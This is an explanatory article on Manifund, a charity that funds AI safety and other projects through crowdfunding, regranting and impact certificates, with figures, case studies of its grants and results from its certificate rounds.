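# Manifund: regranting, impact certificates and crowdfunding for AI safety

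## What Manifund is and how a project raises money on it

Manifund is a US charity that runs a public fundraising website. People post proposals for charitable projects there, and anyone with an account can comment or pledge money. Many of the projects are in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Others deal with biosecurity, animal welfare, forecasting or global health. Manifund has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

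Projects on Manifund raise money in several ways. In open crowdfunding, donors pick proposals themselves, much as they would on Kickstarter. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Manifund has also run markets in impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. Investors buy them early, hoping that a funder will buy them later if the project succeeds.

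### Origin, staff and size

Manifund's legal name is still Manifold for Charity. According to Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets applied for $500,000 in March 2022 to set up the charity. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a crypto exchange that collapsed later that year.

The website followed in early 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Manifold to build a market in impact certificates for a round of small forecasting grants. Manifold's programmers were busy, so Austin Chen, one of the company's founders, hired Rachel Weinberg for six weeks and then full-time. Chen gave this account in 2023 in the comments under Manifund's announcement of its regranting programme, after a reader objected to his relationship with Weinberg, whom he had married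 the month before. He said that Alexander and the charity's board of advisors had both had a say before he hired her.

Manifund has stayed very small. In early 2024 it had 1.5 full-time employees, according to *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, its application for growth funding. Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, quotes Chen as writing that the people behind Manifund were "just me" until the latest hire. The hire was Caroline Ellison, former chief executive of Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, give August 10, 2026 as the start date of her full-time job. "Carol" was the pseudonym under which Ellison had been working. Manifund is also involved in the Mox workspace in San Francisco and in Surplus, an incubator for software founders.

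By autumn 2026, Manifund reported that it had sent $18 million to 520 projects. In mid-September, Piancey, citing the charity's data, had reported almost $20 million and nearly 500 projects. The figures don't quite match, and Manifund's own are safer to use. Both sets are totals since 2023. Manifund has grown quickly since its first year, when it sent $2.06 million to 88 projects.

Only $5.64 million of the $18 million, a little under a third, went through regrantors. Manifund does not split up the other $12.4 million beside its headline figures, but some of what it handles is known:

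- It makes the payments for ACX Grants, Alexander's grants programme, which had 42 grantees in 2025 according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).
- It ran a $200,000 round for effective altruism community projects in 2024.
- In 2026 it took on the payouts for a new $1 million round of AI safety grants that an outside team organised.
- Donors have used it for investments and loans of several hundred thousand dollars each.

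So the $18 million is probably a much better measure of the money Manifund handles than of the money people gave because of its website. It also doesn't show how much money is open to proposals from applicants.

### From proposal to payout

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, which accepts any project that benefits the public and that a US charity can legally fund. Most of its grants go to a short list of causes, with AI safety and AI governance prominent among them. Applicants fill in a form with a summary, the project's goals, a budget, the team's track record, the most likely ways the project could fail, and how much they have raised in the past twelve months and from whom. They then set a deadline, a funding goal, and the minimum funding, which is the amount the project must raise on the site before Manifund pays out any pledge.

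From then on nearly everything is public, including the names of the people involved. In 2023 Manifund advised anyone with a sensitive project to apply to other funders. One commenter pointed out that this openness exposes some applicants more than others, because people with rare names are far easier to find with a search engine than people with common ones.

Readers can vote on a proposal and question its author in the comments underneath. Donors should find the comments worth reading, since they can include facts the proposal leaves out. For example, the 2025 appeal by Apart Research, a group that trains new AI safety researchers, listed Esben Kran as a co-founder and advisor. Apart Research explained only in a reply to Chen's comments that Kran was now chairman and interim chief executive, charged with finding a successor, and was also building a for-profit sister company called Seldon.

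Donors load money onto the site before they pledge it. Small donors can pay by card. Austin Chen has said that for larger sums Manifund also takes bank transfers, cryptocurrency and payments from donor-advised funds (accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends gifts). If Manifund rejects a project or it misses its minimum funding, the donor gets the pledged money back.

Manifund releases money only after the project reaches its minimum, the applicant signs a grant agreement, and Manifund approves the grant. Manifund makes the final decision because, legally, the donor has given to Manifund and only recommended the project. Under the July 2026 version of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" when the applicant signs. According to Manifund's *Process for selecting grantees*, staff check that the grant is legal, benefits the public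 and suits the charity's mission. Grant money may not go to campaigning for or against a candidate for office, or to improper private gain. Recipients must also promise not to lobby for legislation, though Manifund waives this in rare cases and keeps its total lobbying within the limit that US tax law sets for charities. Staff who researched the law concluded in Manifund's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship* that each approval needs a written reason and that recipients abroad must keep track of their spending.

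After approval, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it from there. When Manifund launched regranting in 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient, and it still advertises a turnaround of days. Both figures come from the charity itself, and neither includes the time a crowdfunded project spends waiting for pledges. Applicants who plan to quit a job after a successful appeal should know that the agreement sets a maximum but guarantees nothing, since Manifund pays "only to the extent that the Charity has available funds". This condition has some practical importance because the FTX bankruptcy estate is suing the charity.

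The recipient's duties after payment are fairly light. Manifund may ask for a progress report every six months and a final report at the end, but the six-monthly reports are due only on request, so a donor cannot count on seeing them. The recipient needs written consent to change the project substantially and must return any money left at the end. If the recipient misuses the grant, misleads Manifund or stops work, Manifund can withhold further payment or demand repayment. If progress is merely slow, Manifund can reclaim only the unspent balance. Manifund also gets a free licence to publish any research the grant paid for.

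### Fees and fiscal sponsorship

Manifund's fee is about 5%, but it is unclear which donations it applies to. According to Manifund's *Ways to give* page, the charity reserves up to 5% of gifts to its general regranting pool, but the FAQ on the same page lists a 5% fee on donations in general. Someone who needs to receive $20,000 may want to ask Manifund whether the fee applies, or set a goal slightly above $21,000. Bank charges and currency conversion can reduce the amount further.

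Manifund defends the fee as a test of its own worth, arguing that it should stop if donors do not find the service worth 5%. It presents the fee as an alternative to raising money separately for its operations, but it has done both. In early 2024 it applied for $500,000 to pay for more staff and experiments, and its review of 2023 asked readers for donations towards salaries. This may be because the fee brings in too little. Five per cent of $18 million is $900,000 over more than three years, and the total would be lower if Manifund did not charge the fee on every dollar.

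The fee mainly pays for fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives tax-deductible gifts for a person or group without charitable status and passes the money on. A US donor who pays an independent researcher directly gets no tax deduction, and most donor-advised funds will pay only established charities. Donors can instead give to Manifund, which is a charity and makes the grant to the researcher. According to Manifund's 2026 post *Why self fund your regranting*, this makes it possible to fund travel, career changes, independent research and groups too new to have incorporated. Manifund handles the agreement and the bank transfer. Grants can be very small, and those listed in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* include $900 for a student to present work at a machine-learning conference and $32,000 for three months of retraining in AI safety.

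Sponsorship does not make the researcher an employee. The grant may count as taxable income, Manifund will not increase it to cover the tax, and the recipient is legally liable for the project.

Companies can receive money too. Manifund prefers to give them loans or investments rather than gifts, especially for six-figure sums and above, and its general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account. It gives the example of a $400,000 loan that Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF arranged for the research lab Ink & Switch.

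Groups that already have a sponsor get less out of this and may end up paying for sponsorship twice. Apart had an agreement with another sponsor, Ashgro, and set aside $47,600 of its $954,800 budget for it, which is also about 5%.

### Who pays for an open appeal

An appeal by Apart Research, a well-known group, shows how crowdfunding on Manifund works. Its funding was due to run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800, enough for twelve months, and set out what smaller sums would do. With $477,400 it could carry on to the end of the year. It said it needed at least $238,700 to continue research and events for three months. With $120,000 it would survive, but would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

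However, the minimum funding entered on the site was $10,000, about 1% of the goal. The appeal raised about $135,000, more than that minimum, so the pledges went through. If Apart had entered $238,700, the minimum it gave in the text, every donor would have been refunded and Apart would have received nothing. A low minimum is therefore prudent for an applicant, but it removes most of the protection that a conditional pledge seems to offer donors, since their money can go to a project that has raised far too little to do what it proposed.

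Four regrantors gave about $115,000 of the $135,000: Richard Ngo gave $100,000, Ryan Kidd $10,000, Gavin Leech $5,000 and Nuño Sempere $50. Everyone else gave about $20,000 in total. A copy of the appeal on Manifund's development site shows ten of the small pledges, which range from $10 to $60 and add up to $346. At that average, it would take nearly 600 people to raise $20,000 and more than 27,000 to raise the full goal.

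Apart was not unusual. These are the eight projects that drew the most regrantor money between April 2025 and June 2026, with Manifund's figures rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Appeal | Raised in all | From regrantors | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (research on the transition to superintelligent AI) | $365,000 | $365,000 | none |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (the LessWrong forum and the Lighthaven venue) | $238,000 | $135,000 | $103,000 |
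| Lyptus Research (a new AI safety group in Sydney) | $150,000 | $150,000 | none |
| Apart Research | $135,000 | $115,000 | $20,000 |
| Feature film on gradual human disempowerment | $100,000 | $100,000 | none |
| AI Digest (interactive explainers on AI) | $98,000 | $97,000 | $1,000 |
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | $80,000 | none |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | $70,000 | none |

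Regrantors supplied 90% of the total. The list is biased because it ranks projects by regrantor money and would miss one funded only by the public. But across all grants in 2023, donors other than regrantors gave just $95,000 out of $2.01 million, or less than 5%.

Lightcone is the exception, with more than two-fifths of its money from other donors. It runs the forum where much of the AI safety community holds its discussions, so it could appeal to thousands of regular readers. My best guess is that whenever a project does attract many donors, it already had an audience before it asked for money.

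Manifund cites MATS and AI Safety Camp as successes of its open call. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had raised $190,000 by early 2024, and AI Safety Camp had raised $56,000. Both had alumni and a reputation to draw on, and Manifund did not say how much of either sum came from regrantors. For a later AI Safety Camp appeal, the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched each gift, up to a remaining $50,000, until the end of March 2026. The matching took place outside Manifund's site, and donors had to email a receipt to qualify.

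Outright failures are harder to study because Manifund's totals leave out proposals that expired below their minimum. The totals therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate. Apart's appeal counts as a funded project but failed by the group's own standard. It raised 14% of its goal and little more than half of what three months of normal work required.

Manifund has tried to give small donors more weight. In its 2024 community round, it let each participant direct between $100 and $800, and used their choices to divide another $100,000 by quadratic funding. In standard quadratic funding, a project's share depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so a hundred gifts of $1 count a hundred times as much as one gift of $100. The participants were largely spending money that Manifund had given them, so the round tested how a crowd would divide a budget but gave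 little evidence of whether people would contribute their own money.

For most applicants, the public proposal is more useful for getting noticed. Neuronpedia, a platform for examining the inner workings of AI models, began on Manifund with a request for $2,500 that caught regrantors' attention. Manifund says Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Sometimes a regrantor approaches a project first. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply, then gave it $200,000 of its $365,000.

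## Giving through regrantors: choosing them, making grants and judging results

Neel Nanda could make Forethought that offer without a committee's approval because Manifund had given him a regranting budget in 2025. He leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. The arrangement comes from the FTX Future Fund, which distributed about $100 million in the six months its programme ran and came to see regranting as a very promising way to find new people and projects. When Manifund launched its own version in 2023, it kept the basic design but published every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons. Unlike the Future Fund, it didn't pay its regrantors. Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives, and he put off the question of pay.

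Donors who give through regrantors lose control over individual grants. Manifund doesn't let donors veto grants because it thinks vetoes would take a lot of extra coordination and hardly improve the grants. Manifund makes the final decision but expects to defer to its regrantors often. Its programme rules sometimes allow regrantors to fund projects they advise, subject to a stricter check, but generally don't allow them to pay their own salaries.

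### Whom to pick and how much to give them

For the 2025 round, Manifund looked for people with good taste, meaning a record of backing people and projects early and being right. They also needed time, ideally at least five hours a month, to talk to applicants and write up grants. Manifund wanted a spread of cities, research topics and employers so that the group would hear about projects other funders miss. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who can already get good projects funded. Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a grantmaking organisation, was an exception. Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000, so a Manifund budget would let him make small ones. In 2026 Manifund relaxed the rule and said it would welcome grantmakers from Longview and from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work (called Open Philanthropy until 2025).

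People with good judgment about grants often don't have much time to make them. In 2023 an anonymous donor picked five people with strong credentials, each with a maximum budget of about $400,000, and Manifund picked 11 others, some with no record of grantmaking, at about $50,000 each. The first group had $1.4 million in total, initiated five grants and supported 15. The second had $400,000 in total, initiated 11 and supported 41. Manifund said the five were in high demand, and even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception, with nine grants.

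The five still had much of their money in the last weeks of 2023. Hubinger and two others then spent it so quickly that the recommendations exceeded the budget, and Manifund had to turn down two grants it would normally have approved. Manifund concluded that a budget that expires at the end of the year encourages people to wait.

The 2025 round had a similar problem. Manifund announced ten regrantors, but three of them (O'Gara, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu) do not appear in Manifund's list of the round's grants, which runs to June 2026. They may have withdrawn for good reasons. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme and was not among the first ten, made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000.

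Even regrantors who do well may not know in advance what will help them. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker recalled expecting his large professional network to be his advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations. He suspected that people don't naturally look out for new projects when asked for names, and that a share of a $50,000 budget was too small to start an organisation with.

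Because Manifund can't be sure how well a regrantor will do, it starts with a small budget and adds money later. In Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from the summer of 2023, Chen announced an extra $50,000 each for Hubinger and for Marcus Abramovitch, who has also managed a hedge fund. This rewarded their effort in approaching possible recipients and reviewing open applications, since a few weeks was too soon to know whether the grants had worked. Manifund could base later top-ups on better evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*, a copy of Manifund's page from March 2026, gives Becker's budget as $200,000. He had given away about that much by then, and in April he gave another $150,000 to the research group Lyptus, so Manifund had presumably increased his budget.

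### The money from 2023 to 2026

Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million in the second half of 2023, of which $1.5 million came from the anonymous donor. Its regrantors gave away about $1.9 million that year. It then asked Open Philanthropy for money to expand. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* reported a waiting list of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week. Open Philanthropy did not fund Manifund, which nevertheless hoped to move between $10 million and $100 million in 2024 across all its programmes.

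The 2024 round was smaller than the first. Manifund's regrantors had given a total of $5.1 million by the end of the 2025 round, and subtracting the 2023 and 2025 grants leaves roughly $1.2 million for the period between. Manifund announced $2.25 million for 2025, and regrantors gave $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026.

In 2026 Manifund sought $2 million to $5 million. With $2 million, it could give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each initially and top up those who did well. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 more $50,000 each, leaving $1 million in reserve. It later listed more than thirty people it would like to appoint and proposed giving them $50,000 each if it raised the $2 million. This moved the plan towards many small budgets, which was probably the right lesson to draw from 2023.

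It is unclear whether the money came in. Manifund stressed that not everyone it named had agreed, although many had. By late November 2026 it had not publicly announced a total raised or a final group of regrantors. Its running total for regrantors was then $5.64 million, about half a million dollars more than at the end of the 2025 round. Anyone seeking a regrant should check which regrantors have a budget before approaching them.

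Manifund's 2026 plan includes regrantors who give their own money. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, who had good judgement but little cash until their shares became easier to sell. It now invites people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 to become "self-funded regrantors", who choose the grants while Manifund handles the paperwork and payments. Manifund piloted this with a microgrants programme run by the AI researcher Leo Gao, but its appeal doesn't give the pilot's size or results.

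Self-funded regranting can be a useful service. Jueyan Zhang, for example, arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon through Manifund. But it isn't regranting in the original sense, because no donor delegates the decision. Its totals would therefore be weak evidence that outside donors trust Manifund's choice of regrantors.

### Part-timers against professionals

Manifund's main argument for giving to part-time regrantors rather than full-time grantmaking organisations is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Everyone knows of a few good opportunities through their work and friends, while a professional who must give away millions soon runs out of the obvious ones. Manifund also thinks it is easier to add regrantors than to expand a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff. Regrantors can also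 act quickly because each of them decides alone.

Becker accepts much of this, but he expects the quality of one regrantor's grants to fall off faster than a central funder's, because an individual hears about fewer projects. He warns that this makes a regrantor's early grants look unusually strong. If he is right, Manifund should spend new money on more regrantors and be careful about giving more to existing ones. In the 2025 round, however, Nanda gave about $450,000 and Becker himself about $350,000, each well beyond a first $100,000 and together 40% of the total.

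Duplicated effort is another drawback. A commenter on the 2023 launch, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested hiring one full-time person to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors. Chen was open to the idea but wondered what regrantors would then do besides scouting. The same commenter thought much of the value in grantmaking comes from relationships lasting three to ten years, with someone checking on progress. Manifund admitted in its review of 2023 that regrantors had little contact with recipients after making a grant, and that Manifund itself gave no further support. There were exceptions, such as the researcher Joseph Bloom, who sent Abramovitch monthly updates.

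Having many funders can also delay grants. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, two new research groups that every regrantor liked, because nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. A reader of Manifund's 2026 post on early donations proposed that when a large funder later supports a project, part of its grant should repay the small funder who went first. Small funders would then have a reason to back projects they expect others to like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, already does something similar.

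### Are the grants small and early?

Manifund describes regrants as fast, small grants that seed new projects, typically with $5,000 to $50,000. The 2025 round contained 146 grants totalling about $2.0 million, with a mean of a little under $14,000 and a median of about $6,500. Three-quarters were for roughly $10,000 or less, and paid for such things as travel to a conference in New Zealand and a TikTok channel about AI safety. Only one, Nanda's grant to Forethought, reached $200,000, and Longview rarely looks at grants smaller than that.

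Most of the grants fit the description, but they account for less than half of the money. The eight largest recipients received about $1.11 million, or 56% of the total. Forethought alone received 18%, from five regrantors. Grants of $10,000 or less made up about 27%.

Some of the large grants were still early ones. Lyptus was a young group that needed money to keep going, and the film on gradual disempowerment was a new project. But about $712,000, more than a third of the round, went to Forethought, Lightcone, Apart Research and AI Digest, which were all already running. According to Manifund's own guidance, an organisation that has raised $1 million or more probably has a public record and a fundraising team, so large funders should already know about it.

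There are good reasons to make exceptions. Two regrantors who funded Lightcone wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders, which is one of the gaps regranting is supposed to fill. Still, a donor to the general pool should expect much of the gift to go to groups that a well-informed donor could have found alone.

### What the Timaeus grant was worth

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues asked for funding to spend six months testing whether the approach was worth pursuing. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, gave $100,000, and three other regrantors brought the total to about $143,000. This was the group's first research funding. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160 million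 grant from Coefficient Giving.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the early grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. To be conservative, Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in all its years.

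The calculation treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the project's "impact equity" every year. If that fraction is 20%, the imaginary value of Timaeus in both 2023 and 2026 is five times what it raised that year. The value grows 53-fold whatever the fraction is, as long as it stays the same. But the calculation leaves out dilution. If donors also bought 20% in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each round would shrink the 2023 donors' stake by a fifth, leaving them with only 51% of their original stake.

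The $160 million also needs care. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. These changes make a large difference:

| Version of the sum | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Base grant only | 36 | $5.2 million |
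| Full grant, with 20% dilution a year | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Base grant only, with 20% dilution a year | 18 | $2.6 million |

If we count only the base grant, Timaeus barely covers the whole regranting budget, and with dilution it falls well short. Even the lowest figure would be an excellent return for an investor.

A more basic difficulty is that a grantmaker, unlike someone who buys a startup's shares, isn't paying for a claim on future profits. Coefficient Giving was paying for researchers and computing, and would have had to pay more if the same plan had cost more. The $160 million therefore shows that a large funder believed in the team, which is some evidence in its favor, but it doesn't measure what Timaeus had achieved by then, let alone what the first $143,000 achieved.

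The sum also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Jesse Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. He claimed that the grant let it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland confirmed that the group started months earlier, and was "pretty sure" that the public support had played a significant role in winning later grants, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn. This seems a fair case that the grant was very good. Its counterfactual impact was probably some months of Timaeus's work and a better chance of its next grant, and nobody has put a credible dollar value on that.

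### Other successes, and three poor fits

Manifund chose Timaeus and five other "top hits" after the fact. It asked an AI tool, Claude Cowork, to rank all its regrants, and used the first five and the eighth. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a programme that bets on rare hits. That could be true if one success were valuable enough to justify the money spent on all the other grants, so the Timaeus sum matters a lot to its case. But the six hits account for only about $740,000 of the $5.1 million, and readers can't tell from them how the rest turned out.

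The smallest of these grants have the clearest counterfactual impact. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was unsure whether he should ask for support. The grant, which Long called "absolutely clutch", let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

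ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, ran part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff, and it reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media. Becker thought other philanthropists were avoiding China, partly for political reasons.

Joseph Bloom had been working as an independent researcher for six months when a $25,000 regrant from Abramovitch paid for six more. He released SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability research, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. He also collaborated with Neuronpedia, another early regrant recipient. Abramovitch can take only part of the credit, because an outside donor gave Bloom another $25,000 and Bloom already had a strong record.

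Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 in January 2024 for what became the WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions that test an AI model's knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use it as a standard test. Apollo Research, which works on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers, received about $335,000 in 2023 and has grown from eight people to around forty. But Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund calls its funding of Apollo less exciting, and its estimate of a tenfold return depends on a guess at how much Apollo raised from investors in 2026.

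Manifund's short accounts of its successes can be a little too generous. In its 2026 pitch for self-funded regranting, Manifund says that Nanda's $8,000 started Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research in 2024 and that Coefficient Giving then funded "the rest". Richardson had earlier reported that Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000, Open Philanthropy $5,000 and other donors $12,000. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for the polished version for policymakers, which never appeared. Richardson also reported being more confident than Nanda that the grant had been a good one.

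Richardson's review is more useful than the list of successes because it also names three regrants that may have been a poor fit. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a new benchmark. Epoch was already well funded, and it kept most details confidential, so readers couldn't judge the project. Richardson also worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable models. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a site for articles on AI safety that his own organisation was launching and where he became editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the site but pointed out that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could have given to it directly. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which Richardson feared was growing faster than its leaders could manage.

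Two of the three regrantors defended their choices. Gleave answered that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have gained any traction, and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and that WMDP, a similar but older grant, would be a fairer example.

The three grants total $550,000. They seem to belong to the 2024 round, in which case nearly half of that round's money went to grants that Manifund doesn't consider good examples of what regranting is for. Chen noted that in each case a single, very busy regrantor had given $100,000 or more to an established organisation that already had plenty of money. He didn't want to ban such grants, since busy people are often busy because they are good at what they do. He also admitted that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money.

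## Paying for success afterwards: impact certificates and ACX Grants

Regrantors have to judge a project before it starts. If they choose well, Manifund may give them a larger budget, but nobody pays for the result. Impact certificates let donors pay for results. Scott Alexander, quoted in Manifund's *Impact certificates*, argues that donors can tell which projects worked much more easily than they can predict which ones will. It is obvious now, for example, that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. Investors do the forecasting, and they lose their own money if they get it wrong.

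### How a certificate works

A founder posts a proposal with a minimum funding level and offers shares in the project, with the option of keeping some. Investors then bid in an auction, each naming a sum and a valuation for the whole project. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until the shares run out, and every successful bidder pays the price of the lowest successful bid. Suppose a research team needs at least $5,000, and investors bid $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000 and $2,000 at $6,000. All three bids succeed at a valuation of $6,000 and together buy the whole project. As with ordinary pledges, nobody pays if the bids fall short of the minimum.

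Investors can trade their shares while the project runs. When it ends, a retroactive funder decides what the result is worth and offers to buy the shares.

In an example Alexander gave in 2024, he rejects a $50,000 proposal to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway because he doubts the lobbying will work. Two investors disagree, and each pays $25,000 for half the certificates. The law passes, and an animal charity decides that it would have spent up to $75,000 to get such a law. It buys all the certificates for that amount, so each investor receives $37,500, a 50% profit.

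If the law had failed, the investors would have lost everything. To expect to break even, they had to think the law was at least two-thirds likely to pass, since two-thirds of $37,500 is $25,000. They also had to trust the charity to pay. An investor who thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing, and that there is an 80% chance someone then pays the $75,000, should expect to get back only $24,000 of the $25,000.

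For the 2024 market, the retroactive funders were to value a finished project as if it were a proposal certain to succeed. In Manifund's example, a fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, so it would pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference did go well. An investor who paid $20,000 for the certificate and agrees with the fund about the odds would break even on average. To profit, the investor has to judge the project better than the fund does or buy the shares for less.

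A commenter on the announcement worried that investors would take all the benefit. If a project costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder, an ordinary grant costs the funder $1, while a certificate bought at its full value costs $10. The 2024 pricing rule seemed to fix this, because the funder would pay only what it would have granted, adjusted for the odds of success. The commenter then asked about a project that costs $10 and, in the funder's view, has a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. The funder would never have made that grant, so there is no grant amount to adjust. The reply was that each funder might handle such cases differently. This is a serious gap, because certificates are supposed to help projects that an investor believes in and a funder doesn't.

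### Who could invest

Because of US securities law, *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* limited buyers in the first round to accredited investors, who needed a net worth above $1 million or an income of at least $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 for a married couple). Lawyers consulted by the FTX Future Fund had thought impact markets were legal with that restriction. Alexander wasn't fully confident in their judgment because he thought they worked for FTX, and he promised to refund up to $20,000 if the government stopped the experiment. Investors could keep their profits and would probably owe tax on them.

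The second round, built around an essay contest, also required investors to be accredited. Manifund soon introduced a currency that let everyone else invest, announcing it in *hectoMana tax deductible gambling chips*. Holders could buy shares with the currency but could cash out only to a charity.

In the 2024 ACX Grants market, anyone could invest and treat the purchase as a tax-deductible donation, but all investors had to give their proceeds to charity. Manifund's general explanation of certificates includes both limits, that only accredited investors can invest and that profits can go only to charity.

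So a successful investor in 2024 could turn a $100 donation into, say, a $200 donation. That might appeal to someone who enjoys picking projects and was going to give the money away anyway, but nobody else has a reason to take the risk. A donor who simply likes a project can give to it without learning how the auction works.

### The five rounds

| Round | Projects | Money from investors | Paid afterwards |
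|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 29 listed, 18 funded | $33,220 | $31,125 |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews contest, 2023 | 12 listed | unknown | no winners on Manifund |
| Manifold Community Fund, November 2023 to February 2024 | 25 listed | unknown | $16,000 to 12 projects |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | 9 listed | none | $6,000 in prizes |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | 53 listed, 12 funded | about $50,000 | no purchase announced |

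The forecasting round is the best test, because investors put in real money and a retroactive funder then made offers for every project. Five judges, including Alexander, valued the 18 projects after six months, and he offered the median valuation for each. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that these offers totaled $21,125 and that only one project had made money for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, written during the judging, gives a prize pool of about $40,000, which matches the most Alexander had said he might spend.

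Investors did worse than the totals suggest, because two founders had kept shares worth $4,324 at the final prices. Investors therefore got back at most $26,801, a loss of about 19%.

The one big winner was Benjamin Cosman, who paid $300 for all the shares in a series of workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Max Morawski, who ran them, expected about ten students and got 60. The judges valued the project at $7,500, 25 times what Cosman had paid. But Morawski had sold every share, so the whole reward went to Cosman, and Alexander offered to talk about covering more of Morawski's expenses.

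Alexander and Chen were also skeptical of what the investors chose. The best-funded project spent $8,000 subsidising markets on Polymarket, a betting site, and the judges struggled to see what this added. Chen pointed out that a relative of the founder had put in about $7,400 of the money, so it is weak evidence of what outside investors wanted. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. The judges thought it was worth $6,000. The founder built the site with his own money, and an ordinary grant could have covered his costs without anyone agreeing on a valuation.

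The judges also had to forecast. Devansh Mehta's impact market for journalism in India was unfinished when the six months ended. Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, but the other four judges gave much lower figures and the median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that they had ended up judging the project's prospects, which certificates were supposed to avoid. He gave the whole trial 4 out of 10.

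In the second round, writers who entered Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI could sell their claim to a prize. The first prize was $50,000. In Alexander's example, preserved on a wiki page titled *Manifund*, a writer with a 10% chance of winning might value the claim at $5,000, and an investor who put the chance at 20% would value it at $10,000. They could agree on $7,500. Manifund didn't secure an official partnership with Open Philanthropy in time and attracted few essays, none of which won.

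The Manifold Community Fund, for projects that helped the prediction-market site, tried to fix the design. Judges made offers every month but valued only the work done so far, and nobody accepted an offer until the last round. Software let people trade without finding a partner, but they could bet against a project only if they already owned shares in it, and prices stayed too high. The best projects had raised nothing in advance. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

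The ChinaTalk contest, for essays making a bold prediction about China, ended up as a simple prize. It attracted no investors, and the certificates confused the entrants.

### The 2024 market and its missing buyers

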